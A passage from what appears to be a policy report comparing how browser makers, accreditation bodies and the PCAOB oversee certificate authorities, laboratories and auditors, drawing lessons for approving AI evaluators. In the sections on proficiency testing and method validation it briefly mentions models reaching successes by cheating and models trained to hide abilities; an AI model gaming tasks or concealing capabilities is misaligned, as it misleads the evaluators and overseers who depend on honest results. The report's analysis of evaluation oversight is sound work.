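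Mozilla also announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong, which had audited WoSign. In 2015 Google had pointed out rule violations in WoSign's certificates and said that a competent auditor should have caught many of them. WoSign's next audit also missed some of its worst faults. One bug let an applicant prove control of one domain and then add an unrelated domain to the order. WoSign told Mozilla that this was "too technical" for most auditors to find.

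The auditor had a partial defense, because Mozilla held that an authority is responsible for telling its auditor about problems and that the auditor need not find them all. WoSign had disclosed some problems and withheld others. But Mozilla relied on these audits because it couldn't inspect WoSign directly, and an auditor who overlooks faults in a large share of a client's certificates isn't much use for that purpose.

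The sanction was narrow. It named only the Hong Kong firm and covered only audits submitted to Mozilla. Mozilla could not fine the firm or take away its licence, but it didn't need those powers, because a certificate authority that wanted to stay in Firefox had to hire a different auditor.

### Symantec and the problem of size

Symantec was harder to remove because so many websites depended on it. It sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In 2015 it issued about 2,600 certificates that nobody had requested, some for google.com, according to *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018). Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

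In January 2017 a post to a public Mozilla newsgroup drew attention to another set of doubtful certificates. The number grew from 127 to at least 30,000 as Google asked more questions, according to Google's announcement, quoted in ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Symantec had allowed several other organisations to issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about their security weaknesses for some time, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

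Removing Symantec overnight would have put warnings on a large part of the web, so Google did it in stages. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, lists the stages. Chrome 65 rejected anything that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, planned for April 2018, rejected certificates issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest. Chrome 70 began rejecting the rest that October, starting with a small percentage of users. Symantec, meanwhile, decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, instead of rebuilding its systems.

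Symantec seems to have been treated more leniently because of its size. Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, judged the final plan significantly milder than Google's first proposal. Mozilla then postponed the last stage of its own plan because well over 1% of the million most popular websites still had a Symantec certificate that Firefox was about to reject. DigiCert was offering free replacements, but many website operators had not yet switched. Mozilla admitted that waiting added to the risk for users. This is a case of concentration weakening an approving body. Symantec eventually lost its place, but more than a year and a half after the newsgroup post.

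### Removal by log timestamp

Chrome can now apply a cut-off date to the earliest log timestamp in a certificate instead of the date the authority wrote on it. An authority would need a log operator's help to backdate a certificate, so WoSign's trick no longer works.

Google first announced a removal of this kind on 27 June 2024, for Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, rather than a single disaster. Hours before the announcement, Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, had written about Entrust's persistent problems with Mozilla and other root stores, going back to 2020.

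Chrome's cut-off for new Entrust certificates was the end of 11 November 2024. If a shop had bought a one-year certificate on 1 November, Chrome would have accepted it until it expired, giving the shop almost a year to switch to another authority without its customers noticing. If the shop had bought the same certificate two weeks later, visitors using an up-to-date version of Chrome would have seen a full-page warning. Companies could still set their own computers to accept Entrust certificates on internal networks. Apple and Mozilla chose cut-offs later the same month, according to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers.

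On 30 May 2025 Google announced that it would do the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons as for Entrust, but most of the worrying behaviour had emerged over the previous year. The Stack reported that Chunghwa had wrongly issued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and then resisted requests to revoke them. Google tells website operators to check whether the Chinese name of Taiwan's cabinet appears as the issuer of their certificate, so the decision probably affected government sites too.

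Google thus removed three authorities within a year, though none had suffered anything like the attack on DigiNotar. It could probably be this strict because a cut-off date does little harm to websites. If every removal had broken thousands of sites overnight, Google would have had to wait for a much more serious failure.

A cut-off date leaves certificates issued before it valid, so it is the wrong tool when bad certificates are already in circulation. It would not have blocked the fake Google certificate used in the DigiNotar attack. It is better suited to cases where an authority has become careless and the main worry is what it may do next.

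### Objections to the browser makers' power

Ken Dawber, a commenter on the DigiNotar decision, complained that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". He wanted outsiders to decide such cases, and a competent authority to take over DigiNotar's work in the meantime. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to be in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could switch to another browser.

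Veditz's answer is right about DigiNotar, since an outside tribunal would have been far too slow while attackers were using the certificates. It is less convincing for a case like Netlock's. Most people have never heard of a root store and won't change browsers over one. An authority that is no longer trusted by Chrome, the most popular browser, has effectively lost the market for public websites, even if Mozilla and Apple still trust it. The written rules offer it little protection, since Mozilla can remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason" and Google also acts at its sole discretion.

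In practice, browser makers have been more restrained than their rules require. They published their reasons in all these cases and usually gave websites months to adapt. They have also sometimes listened to the authorities. According to Google's *Moving Forward, Together*, Google proposed keeping each root in Chrome's store for at most seven years, then raised the limit to fifteen, partly because of the authorities' feedback. But this restraint depends on the goodwill of a few companies and could disappear if their management changed.

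Google also has a conflict of interest, because it runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services. When Google moved against Symantec in 2017, a user on the forum of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, asked half-jokingly in sahsanu's thread *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* whether this had anything to do with Google starting its own authority. Another user thought a more likely explanation was that Symantec had failed to follow the rules.

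The evidence favours the second user. Mozilla also planned to remove Symantec, and Symantec's business went to DigiCert, not Google. But Google still has a conflict of interest, and a subtler bias would be hard to detect. It might be a little more patient with its own authority than with a rival that made the same mistakes. Outsiders can compare the two using the public incident reports, which is a decent safeguard, but nobody outside Google can overrule its decisions.

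The third objection is that authorities choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client, and browser makers can't send inspectors into audit firms, as the American regulator does with auditors of listed companies. But browser makers can demand a second audit from a different firm at the authority's expense, and they can stop accepting an auditor's work, as happened to Ernst & Young Hong Kong. That must have made an impression on other audit firms, though it is a single case.

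Auditors also played a small part in uncovering the big scandals. A Chrome user ran into the fake Google certificate, GitHub reported WoSign, and a newsgroup post set off the Symantec investigation. Audits may still be useful, since nobody hears about the faults that an authority fixes before its auditor arrives. But if browser makers had relied on audits alone, WoSign and Symantec would probably have stayed in the root stores for much longer.

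### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union tried to take part of the decision away from browser makers. Its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity and trust services had created "qualified" website certificates, which confirm the legal identity of a site's owner. National supervisors approve the authorities that issue them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed amending Article 45 of the regulation to require browsers to recognise these certificates and display the owner's name.

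Supporters had a reasonable case. A shopper may well want to know which company runs a website, and browsers had largely stopped showing this. It also seemed odd that a few mostly American companies could shut out a European authority that its own government had examined and approved, with no court or regulator involved.

Security researchers feared that browsers would have to accept any authority a member state vouched for, even one that failed the browsers' own tests. A government that controlled or pressured one such authority could then obtain certificates for any website and read the traffic of people anywhere in the Union. The draft also barred mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation, and critics worried that this would stop browsers from insisting on safeguards such as public logging. Mozilla campaigned against the text, and several hundred scientists signed an open letter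 in November 2023. The DigiNotar case supported their concern, since Mozilla had kept accepting some of the hacked authority's certificates for several days because a government had vouched for them.

Under the final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, which came into force in May 2024, browsers must recognise qualified certificates and show the identity information in a user-friendly way. But a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law, leaves them free to decide how they secure connections, check domain names and encrypt traffic. The Commission gave the same interpretation in a statement. A website can therefore use an ordinary certificate from an authority in the browser's root store for the encrypted connection, and a qualified one to show who owns the site.

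A browser maker may also take precautionary measures against a qualified certificate if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach. It must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor in writing. The supervisor investigates and, if it decides the certificate should keep its qualified status, asks the browser maker to end the measures.

This is a sensible compromise, because states are good at knowing which companies legally exist and browser makers at judging whether an authority's systems are secure. But some of the protection for browsers is in a recital and a statement, which guide how courts read a law but don't bind them as an article would, so a court could still give the states more than the researchers think they conceded.

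### What AI could borrow from browsers

Browser makers have their own commercial interests, but they mostly want what their users want from a certificate authority, because people will blame the browser if somebody steals their bank password. No body that approves AI evaluators is in quite this position. A large cloud platform or a group of hospitals could come close if it refused to use any model without a report from an evaluator it had approved. However, it would need a lot of buying power to enforce its decision, whereas a browser maker can enforce its own on millions of computers with a software update.

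The evidence is harder to copy. A bank that finds a certificate for its website that it didn't request in a public log knows at once that something is wrong. Most evidence about AI evaluations is confidential, and outsiders often can't tell that an evaluation took place, let alone whether the evaluator did it well. Evaluators could enter each evaluation in a public register on the day it starts, so that people would notice if a report never appeared. This would be useful, but less so than Certificate Transparency, because an entry wouldn't show that an evaluator had missed a dangerous capability, and another skilled team might need weeks to find out.

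Mozilla's rule on audit contracts would be easier to adopt. An approving body could refuse to rely on any evaluator whose contract lets the developer withhold the full report from that body. The report could stay confidential from everyone else, as Mozilla's Detailed Controls Reports will. OpenAI's veto over what its assessors publish would be compatible with this rule only if it didn't cover reports to the approving body.

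Cut-off dates could work for evaluators too. An approving body that lost confidence in an evaluator could reject its new reports but keep accepting the old ones, at least if it suspected carelessness rather than fraud. Developers release new models so often that the old reports would soon stop mattering. But websites leaving Entrust could easily switch to one of many other authorities, and a developer would have more trouble switching in a field with only a couple of capable evaluators.

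## How testing laboratories are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025

Regulators and customers who rely on a testing laboratory usually leave the job of judging it to an accreditation body, whereas browser makers judge certificate authorities themselves. The accreditation body checks the laboratory against an international standard called ISO/IEC 17025. For example, a company that wants to sell a phone in the United States needs a laboratory to measure the radio signals the phone gives off. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, considers an accredited laboratory competent to test the types of equipment its accreditation covers (FCC, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies*, 2025).

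Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish ISO/IEC 17025. *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), as the standard is titled, applies to organisations of any size that do laboratory work, so a ten-person group that tests AI models could apply for accreditation. A developer's own testing team could apply too, because the standard doesn't require a laboratory to be independent of the company whose products it tests.

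### The chain above the laboratory

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. The British accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). NIST, the US federal standards agency, runs one of the American bodies and has amended its procedures to follow the 2017 versions of ISO/IEC 17011 and ISO/IEC 17025. The FCC recognises four bodies that can accredit laboratories in the United States, so laboratories there have more choice than those in the European Union.

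Accreditation bodies worldwide evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, as European law requires in Europe. Regional groups organise these evaluations, and a body that passes can join an international recognition arrangement whose members accept one another's accreditations. A British hospital can then rely on an Italian laboratory without asking UKAS to visit the laboratory.

Until the end of 2025 there were two such arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the one for laboratories and inspectors, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, announced on 1 January that it had taken over the work of both organisations, with a single arrangement. Existing accreditations remain valid, the old marks can stay on certificates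 during the transition, and the regional groups continue as before. According to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, the society shortened its name to Global ACI in April, and its participants include accreditation bodies and other stakeholders from 142 countries.

The merger makes the system easier to follow but doesn't change who checks whom. The association at the top is made up of the same accreditation bodies that evaluate one another. The main check on the system is that governments and large customers can refuse to accept an accreditation, as the FCC has done.

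### What a laboratory has to show

Assessors examine how a laboratory is managed and whether it can do the technical work. *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from the American accreditation body IAS, lists staff, methods, equipment, traceability and the validity of results among the things assessors evaluate.

The standard's first requirement is impartiality. A laboratory has to identify anything that might bias its work, including its ownership and its customers' payments, and show how it deals with the risk. It can still accept those payments, so an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could probably qualify if it had good safeguards on paper. METR's policy of taking no fees from developers is stricter than anything an accreditation body would demand.

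The laboratory must also show that each person is competent for the work they do. For a phone test, this might mean watching an engineer set up the antenna. Competence would be harder to show for an AI evaluator, because much of the skill lies in getting a model to perform at its best, and there is no settled way to test people on that skill.

The rules on methods would probably help AI evaluation the most. A laboratory must verify that it can carry out a standard method properly, and it must validate any method it develops itself by showing that the method is fit for its purpose. Validation might have caught the shortcuts that inflated METR's first time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4, for example if people had read a sample of the successful runs before METR used the method on a new model. The standard also requires laboratories to have procedures for handling complaints and nonconforming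 work, and to take corrective action when they discover faulty work.

Laboratories must also evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. Suppose a model completes 108 of 270 tasks, a success rate of 0.40. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the evaluator cares about, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06 either way. But the model might have done much better with a different prompt or a bigger budget, and this kind of uncertainty is often larger and much harder to quantify.

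Traceability is the most awkward requirement to apply to AI. It requires an unbroken chain of calibrations connecting the laboratory's instrument to an accepted reference. The antenna in the phone test is compared with a better antenna, and so on up to a national standard. There is no national standard for hacking ability. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use an agreed method or reference material when no physical unit is suitable, so evaluators could in principle agree on a fixed set of tasks and a model that never changes. They would need a developer willing to keep that model available for years.

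### Scope, visits and suspension

A laboratory first tells the accreditation body which tests and methods it wants covered, and these become the scope of its accreditation. Assessors then examine its documents and usually visit. If they find serious faults, the American federal programme may require another visit at the laboratory's expense before granting accreditation, according to a copy of the regulation published by Lexaris. At UKAS, as under the EU regulation, the assessors don't make the final decision.

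Accreditation bodies then reassess laboratories periodically. The FCC requires its laboratories to be reassessed at least every two years. The American programme's rules, in Part 285 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover renewals, monitoring visits, changes of scope, suspension and revocation. NIST's *Handbook 150* (2020) sets out the procedure for each. A suspended laboratory can regain its accreditation by fixing the problem, but one whose accreditation has been revoked must start again.

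Losing accreditation hurts a laboratory less than removal from a browser hurts a certificate authority. If the law doesn't require accreditation and customers don't ask for it, the laboratory can keep operating without it.

A narrow scope lets relying parties know exactly what the assessors examined. But AI evaluators change their methods every few months, and a first accreditation of a British medical laboratory took between six and twelve months before the pandemic. An evaluator's best tests might therefore always be too new for its accreditation to cover. Accreditation bodies can reduce this problem by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add similar methods within a defined field without asking each time. They would have to trust the evaluator's own validation, though, and they have little experience of how good that is.

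### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

Assessors review a laboratory's paperwork and visit it to see whether it follows good procedures. They also check whether it gets the right answer through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares their results. For AI, the item could be a model.

Imagine that ten evaluators measure how often one model succeeds at a set of hacking tasks. Nine report success rates between 0.33 and 0.46, and the tenth, Evaluator J, reports 0.54. The organiser takes the median, 0.40, as the assigned value, its best estimate of the right answer, and uses a standard deviation of 0.05 to judge how far off each evaluator is. Evaluator J's score is

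z = (0.54 − 0.40) / 0.05 = 2.8

By the usual convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one of 3 or above, or −3 or below, is unsatisfactory. Scores in between are questionable, so Evaluator J would have to look for a fault in its work.

The z-score ignores how precise each evaluator said its result was. Another score, called En, takes this into account. Suppose the organiser had instead asked an expert laboratory for the assigned value, and the expert had also found 0.40, with an expanded uncertainty (roughly a 95% margin) of 0.04. Evaluator J gave its own margin as 0.06. Then

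En = (0.54 − 0.40) / √(0.06² + 0.04²) = 0.14 / 0.072 ≈ 1.94

An En between −1 and 1 is a pass, so Evaluator J fails.

A model's success rate depends partly on the evaluator, whereas a steel bar is the same length whoever measures it. If the ten evaluators had been measuring a bar, Evaluator J's result would almost certainly have been a mistake. With a model, Evaluator J may have been better at drawing out what it could do. The step from 0.40 to 0.54 is an improvement of 35%, and the UK AI Security Institute got a bigger one on its hacking test just by raising the model's budget. If Evaluator J was the best of the ten, the test has penalised it for that. The others would learn to test models the way everyone else does, and evaluators across the field could end up agreeing with one another while underestimating how dangerous a model is.

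But Evaluator J could also be wrong. It might have counted successes that the model got by cheating, and neither score would show whether it did this or tested better. An expert laboratory would help only if it were better than the participants at getting a model to perform at its best.

An evaluator can also improve its En score by reporting a wider margin. If Evaluator J had given its margin as 0.15 instead of 0.06, its En would have fallen to about 0.90, a pass. Reporting the wider margin might even be more honest, given how much depends on the budget, but a customer would learn less from it.

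An organiser could deal with some of this by fixing the prompts, the budget and the scoring rules in advance. The results should then agree, and an evaluator whose result differs has probably made a mistake. This would work well for catching sloppy scoring, but it wouldn't show who is best at finding hidden abilities. To test that, the organiser could let evaluators try as hard as they liked, have reviewers discard the successes that involved cheating, and compare each evaluator's success rate with the highest one left. Evaluator J might then set the standard. A third option is to train a model to hide a known ability and see who finds it. The organiser would already know the right answer, though an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody planned.

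### Immensa and the accreditation that wasn't there

In September 2021, people in England started getting contradictory COVID-19 test results. At one school in Bristol, 62 people tested positive on rapid tests, but 60 of them then tested negative on the PCR test meant to confirm the infection. The cause was a laboratory in Wolverhampton belonging to a private company, Immensa, where staff had set the wrong thresholds for how much virus counted as a positive result. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) first estimated that the laboratory had wrongly reported about 43,000 tests as negative between 2 September and 12 October, about a tenth of those it ran. A later paper, *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results*, put the number at around 39,000.

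When the news came out, a government spokesperson said the laboratory was fully accredited. UKAS replied that it had accredited neither Immensa nor its sister company Dante Labs, according to Full Fact's *Government hasn’t explained differing statements on lab accused of inaccurate Covid-19 results*. The government then said instead that the laboratory had passed an independent quality audit.

A panel of UKHSA staff who had not been involved investigated how this happened. Their report, *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, covers the government's conduct and leaves Immensa's to others. Both of Immensa's contracts with NHS Test and Trace, which ran the testing programme, required UKAS accreditation. Officials decided not to apply those clauses and apparently never recorded the decision. To join the list of approved suppliers, unaccredited companies only had to say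 they were willing to get accredited.

Officials relaxed the rule because even an accredited laboratory would have needed UKAS to extend its accreditation to cover the new tests, and UKAS had stopped visiting laboratories for about six months in 2020. NHS Test and Trace instead made its own audit form with 34 criteria, which its scientists filled in mostly from documents that the laboratories sent them. This was a reasonable substitute in the first wave, but there was no plan to return to proper accreditation, and staff did not always use the form as intended. Immensa's laboratory started testing in January 2021 without a completed form. Officials tried and failed six or seven times to complete it before that contract ended in March.

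Accreditation was one of the 34 criteria, and the assessors marked it as approved. The note on the form mentions an email in which Immensa made enquiries to UKAS. The assessors also recorded that Dante's laboratory in Italy, which did some of the work, was accredited there. The Italian accreditation body later told the panel that the laboratory was registered but not accredited, which NHS Test and Trace could have checked with it a year earlier.

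In December 2020, Immensa applied to UKAS for accreditation under ISO 15189, the equivalent standard for medical laboratories, but only for the tests it sold to private customers. By August 2021 it had changed the machine named in the application from a PerkinElmer to a Nonacus. On 17 September, UKAS's assessors recommended accreditation for the Nonacus machine, subject to conditions. In the same weeks, the laboratory was using the PerkinElmer machine for its government work, with the wrong thresholds. UKAS had done nothing wrong, since nobody had asked it to look at that machine. If it had granted the accreditation, though, most people would have taken "an accredited laboratory" to mean that the laboratory's COVID-19 tests were sound.

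It is unclear whether accreditation would have prevented the errors. The panel did not think fixing any single weakness in the contracts or the monitoring would necessarily have done so, and an accredited laboratory can still enter a wrong number. NHS Test and Trace eventually completed the audit form for the second contract on 26 August, a week before the errors began. Closer attention to the results might have helped more. The share of Immensa's tests that were positive rose from 0.8% on 10 September to 6.9% the next day, then fell to 0.5% by 15 September, but nobody noticed at the time. UKHSA has since changed its reporting so that it can monitor positivity rates across the country.

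The panel recommended that UKHSA normally require UKAS accreditation. For emergencies, it wanted published stages, agreed with UKAS, through which a new laboratory would work towards accreditation by a known date. This would suit AI evaluation quite well, because developers also release models before anyone could accredit the tests for them, and a provisional approval that expires is safer than a requirement that everyone ignores.

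### The FCC and the "bad labs"

The FCC no longer thought accreditation was enough for its laboratories. Until 2025 it checked only whether a laboratory could test accurately, not who owned it, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices*. But a laboratory sees confidential details of new products before they go on sale, and a government that controlled it could steal them. The FCC also worried that such a laboratory might help unsafe equipment get into American networks.

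Under rules adopted in May 2025, the FCC will not recognise a laboratory if a "prohibited entity" owns 10% or more of it or can direct its work. Prohibited entities include foreign adversaries designated by the US Commerce Department and companies on several government lists. Laboratories must report every owner with a stake of at least 5%. The same rules apply to the organisations that certify devices and to accreditation bodies.

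The first proceedings began on 8 September 2025, against seven laboratories that the FCC (2025) said the Chinese government owned or controlled. By the end of April 2026, the agency had withdrawn or denied recognition for 23 laboratories, according to the FCC (2026).

The case of SGS-CSTC, a laboratory in Shenzhen, shows how strict the ownership limit is. A subsidiary of the Swiss testing company SGS owns 85% of the business, and a Chinese state-owned company owns the other 15%. The laboratory argued that the Chinese owner had no control because the SGS subsidiary appointed seven of the ten directors and chose the general manager. D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*, reports that the FCC still withdrew recognition on 13 November because the 15% stake exceeded the limit. The FCC did not have to show that any measurement was wrong.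 Even this simple case took half a year from the FCC's first notice in May.

A fixed limit like this will sometimes exclude a good laboratory, but the FCC can enforce it without having to prove who really controls a company. ISO/IEC 17025 leaves assessors to judge each laboratory's safeguards, which is fairer but easier to get around with a persuasive argument. A body that approves AI evaluators could use both, setting a hard limit on how much of an evaluator a developer may own and judging everything else case by case.

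In June 2026 the FCC began proceedings against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, for reasons unrelated to ownership. FCC staff had found that 33 approved devices relied on identical test reports, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted that the reports were false and blamed poor checking by its reviewers, according to the FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026). SLG-CPC needed accreditation to take part in the programme, so its accreditation body, which the FCC didn't name, had presumably visited and not noticed.

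An assessor who spends a few days at a laboratory and reads a sample of its reports could easily miss this sort of fraud. It is much easier to spot when all the reports are in one place. The FCC receives and publishes the test data for every device that gets a certificate, which works a bit like the public logs that expose bad website certificates. This is another argument for a register of AI evaluations, at least if the register holds the reports and not just their titles.

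The FCC's strictness has made testing scarcer because the agency depended so heavily on Chinese laboratories. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that they tested more than 82% of the new devices approved in 2025. American laboratories tested only 3.6% in 2024. In *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), the FCC acknowledged that removing laboratories had reduced the supply of testing. It created a faster queue for some new kinds of device if the manufacturer uses a laboratory in the United States or in a country with a reciprocal agreement.

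On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to go further and stop recognising any laboratory, certifier or accreditation body in countries without such an agreement, including China. This time it gave the industry until 1 December 2028. It could drop 23 laboratories quickly, but dropping most of its testing capacity overnight would have kept most new phones out of American shops. China's commerce ministry objected that the ban would raise costs and delay products, and said it had repeatedly offered talks on mutual recognition, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). The ministry is defending its own industry, but it is probably right that the ban would raise costs.

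The FCC's decisions also show the limits of international recognition. Accreditation accepted by every member of Global ACI is evidence that a laboratory is competent, but it was never meant to establish whether a government should trust the laboratory's owners with its secrets. Governments will face the same question about foreign AI evaluators, who may see unreleased models and details of how to bypass their safeguards.

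### Certificates for AI management systems

A company can also get an accredited certificate for how it manages AI, which is easy to confuse with a test of its models. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Australian accreditation body NATA, calls it the world's first standard of its kind. An auditor who certifies a company against it might check that somebody is responsible for assessing risks and that the company acts on their findings.

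ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. It supplements the general standard for management system certifiers with rules specific to AI, including what auditors must know. The same accreditation body can accredit both these certifiers and laboratories, but it looks for different skills in each.

| | Testing laboratory | Certifier of AI management systems |
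|---|---|---|
| Standard for the assessor | ISO/IEC 17025 | ISO/IEC 42006, with the general standard for certifiers |
| What the assessor examines | A product, sample or model | How an organisation manages AI |
| What the customer gets | A test result | A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 |

A developer could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a model that gives useful advice on making nerve agents, if it followed its procedures but its tests were poor. The certificate is still worth having, because a company with no procedures probably won't test its models well. But a hospital that wants to know how often a diagnostic model misses a tumour needs a test result. The European Union's notified bodies, which assess products before sale, may need to be skilled in both auditing procedures and testing products. Proposals to license AI auditors as a profession would examine individuals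 instead of organisations.

### Accredited laboratories and AI

Some laboratories close to AI already hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. The Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Certyfikat akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2025) confirms that the testing laboratories of the Łukasiewicz Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in Katowice are accredited. The certificate refers readers to a separate document for the activities it covers. The institute's name does not show whether its accreditation extends to testing AI models, just as Immensa's application to UKAS showed nothing about its other machine.

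Accreditation of ordinary software testing is further along. In January 2026 the Malaysian accreditation body, JSM (2026), issued a scope of accreditation to a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur for testing software qualities including reliability, security and usability. The scope names the standard the laboratory works to and runs until January 2031. This is a useful precedent because software has no physical unit of measurement either. However, software testers usually check a product against a written specification, and nobody writes a complete specification of what a large language model should be able to do.

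Standards for AI tests are also starting to appear. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and related parts of the series cover red teaming and systems that generate content from prompts. An accreditation body could cite documents like these in a laboratory's scope. UKAS has so far concentrated instead on how the organisations it accredits may use AI in their own work. Its *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) adds no new requirements, and the existing standards still govern.

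The easiest AI test to accredit would be a narrow one, such as running a published benchmark on a named model with a fixed budget and reporting the score with its uncertainty. Assessors could watch the evaluator run it, and a proficiency test would work because all evaluators should get roughly the same score. Red teaming would be much harder to accredit, since a good red team succeeds by thinking of an attack that isn't in anyone's written method. An accreditation body could still check that the team keeps proper records and can repeat the attacks it reports, but it would need another way to judge whether the team is good at finding attacks.

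## How the United States oversees the firms that audit listed companies

Every company listed on an American stock exchange must publish yearly accounts and pay an outside audit firm to check them. Until 2002, the big audit firms checked one another, much as accreditation bodies still do. After a series of scandals, Congress gave that job to a new inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It has been inspecting audit firms for about two decades, so researchers have had time to study whether checking the auditors makes audits better.

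### Peer review, Enron and Arthur Andersen

From the late 1970s, each large audit firm regularly hired another to review its quality controls. The profession's association ran the programme, and the profession paid for the board that supervised it. In about 25 years, no major firm failed a review. Only a few firms were that large, so a harsh reviewer could expect a harsh review from one of the others.

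The weakness became obvious at Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms. Its client Enron, an energy company, had hidden debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and a partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Within weeks, Deloitte finished a peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

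That autumn Andersen's staff had shredded large numbers of Enron documents while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, was starting to investigate. The Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstruction in March 2002. A jury convicted it in June, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. That summer another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, in July.

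### Registration, inspection and discipline

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC controls it quite tightly. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget and rules. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has also been able to dismiss board members at will.

A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a listed company. To register, it has to disclose its clients, its fees, its quality control policies and any legal proceedings against it. Registration is much less demanding than laboratory accreditation, because nobody visits the firm to see whether it can do the work. The PCAOB mostly checks the firm's competence by inspecting audits it has already signed.

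The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) says that inspectors pick many audits because they look risky and some at random, then read the auditor's working papers on the most difficult parts. The firm cannot limit or influence the choice. METR, by contrast, had to start with transcripts that OpenAI had picked.

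If the inspectors still think something is wrong after talking to the audit team, they write it up and the firm replies in writing. The firm also has 30 days to challenge a draft of the inspection report before the board members, and it can ask the SEC to review the final version before anyone else sees it. The public part of the report covers faults in individual audits. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within a year. This encourages firms to fix the problems, but investors may rely on a firm for more than a year without knowing about a weakness the PCAOB has already found.

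The PCAOB can fine firms, revoke their registration and bar individual auditors. It completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024 and the lowest number since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets most of its money from a yearly levy on listed companies and on broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities. Its operating revenue in 2025 was $376.1 million, according to the trade publication Accounting Today. Audit firms pay only small fees, so they can't punish the PCAOB by withholding money, and they can't switch to a more lenient inspector. Money from fines funds scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB has no financial reason to impose more fines.

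### Rules on independence

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, but the decision belongs to its audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. The act also bars the auditor from keeping the company's books, designing its financial software, valuing its assets, running its internal audits or acting as its manager, lawyer or broker. The auditor may still give tax advice if the audit committee approves.

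Other rules target personal ties. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand it over after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed. In 2011 the PCAOB also considered making companies change their audit firm every so often, but the idea met strong opposition and the board never adopted it.

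American law sets no general limit on the share of its income that an auditor may earn from one client, but the international ethics code for accountants does. If a listed company provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the people who govern the client and have someone outside the firm review the audit. After five years in a row above the limit, the firm normally has to resign as the client's auditor.

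This limit would be hard to copy in AI because there are so few customers. If an evaluator worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord and earned the same from each, each would provide 16.7% of its income, which is over the limit. An evaluator would need other clients, such as governments or large buyers of AI, or a limit designed for a much smaller market.

### What the inspectors find

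The figure most people watch is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the PCAOB inspected 143 firms in 2025 and looked at parts of 780 audits of public companies. The table combines Jha's figures for 2024 and 2025 with the PCAOB's own for 2023.

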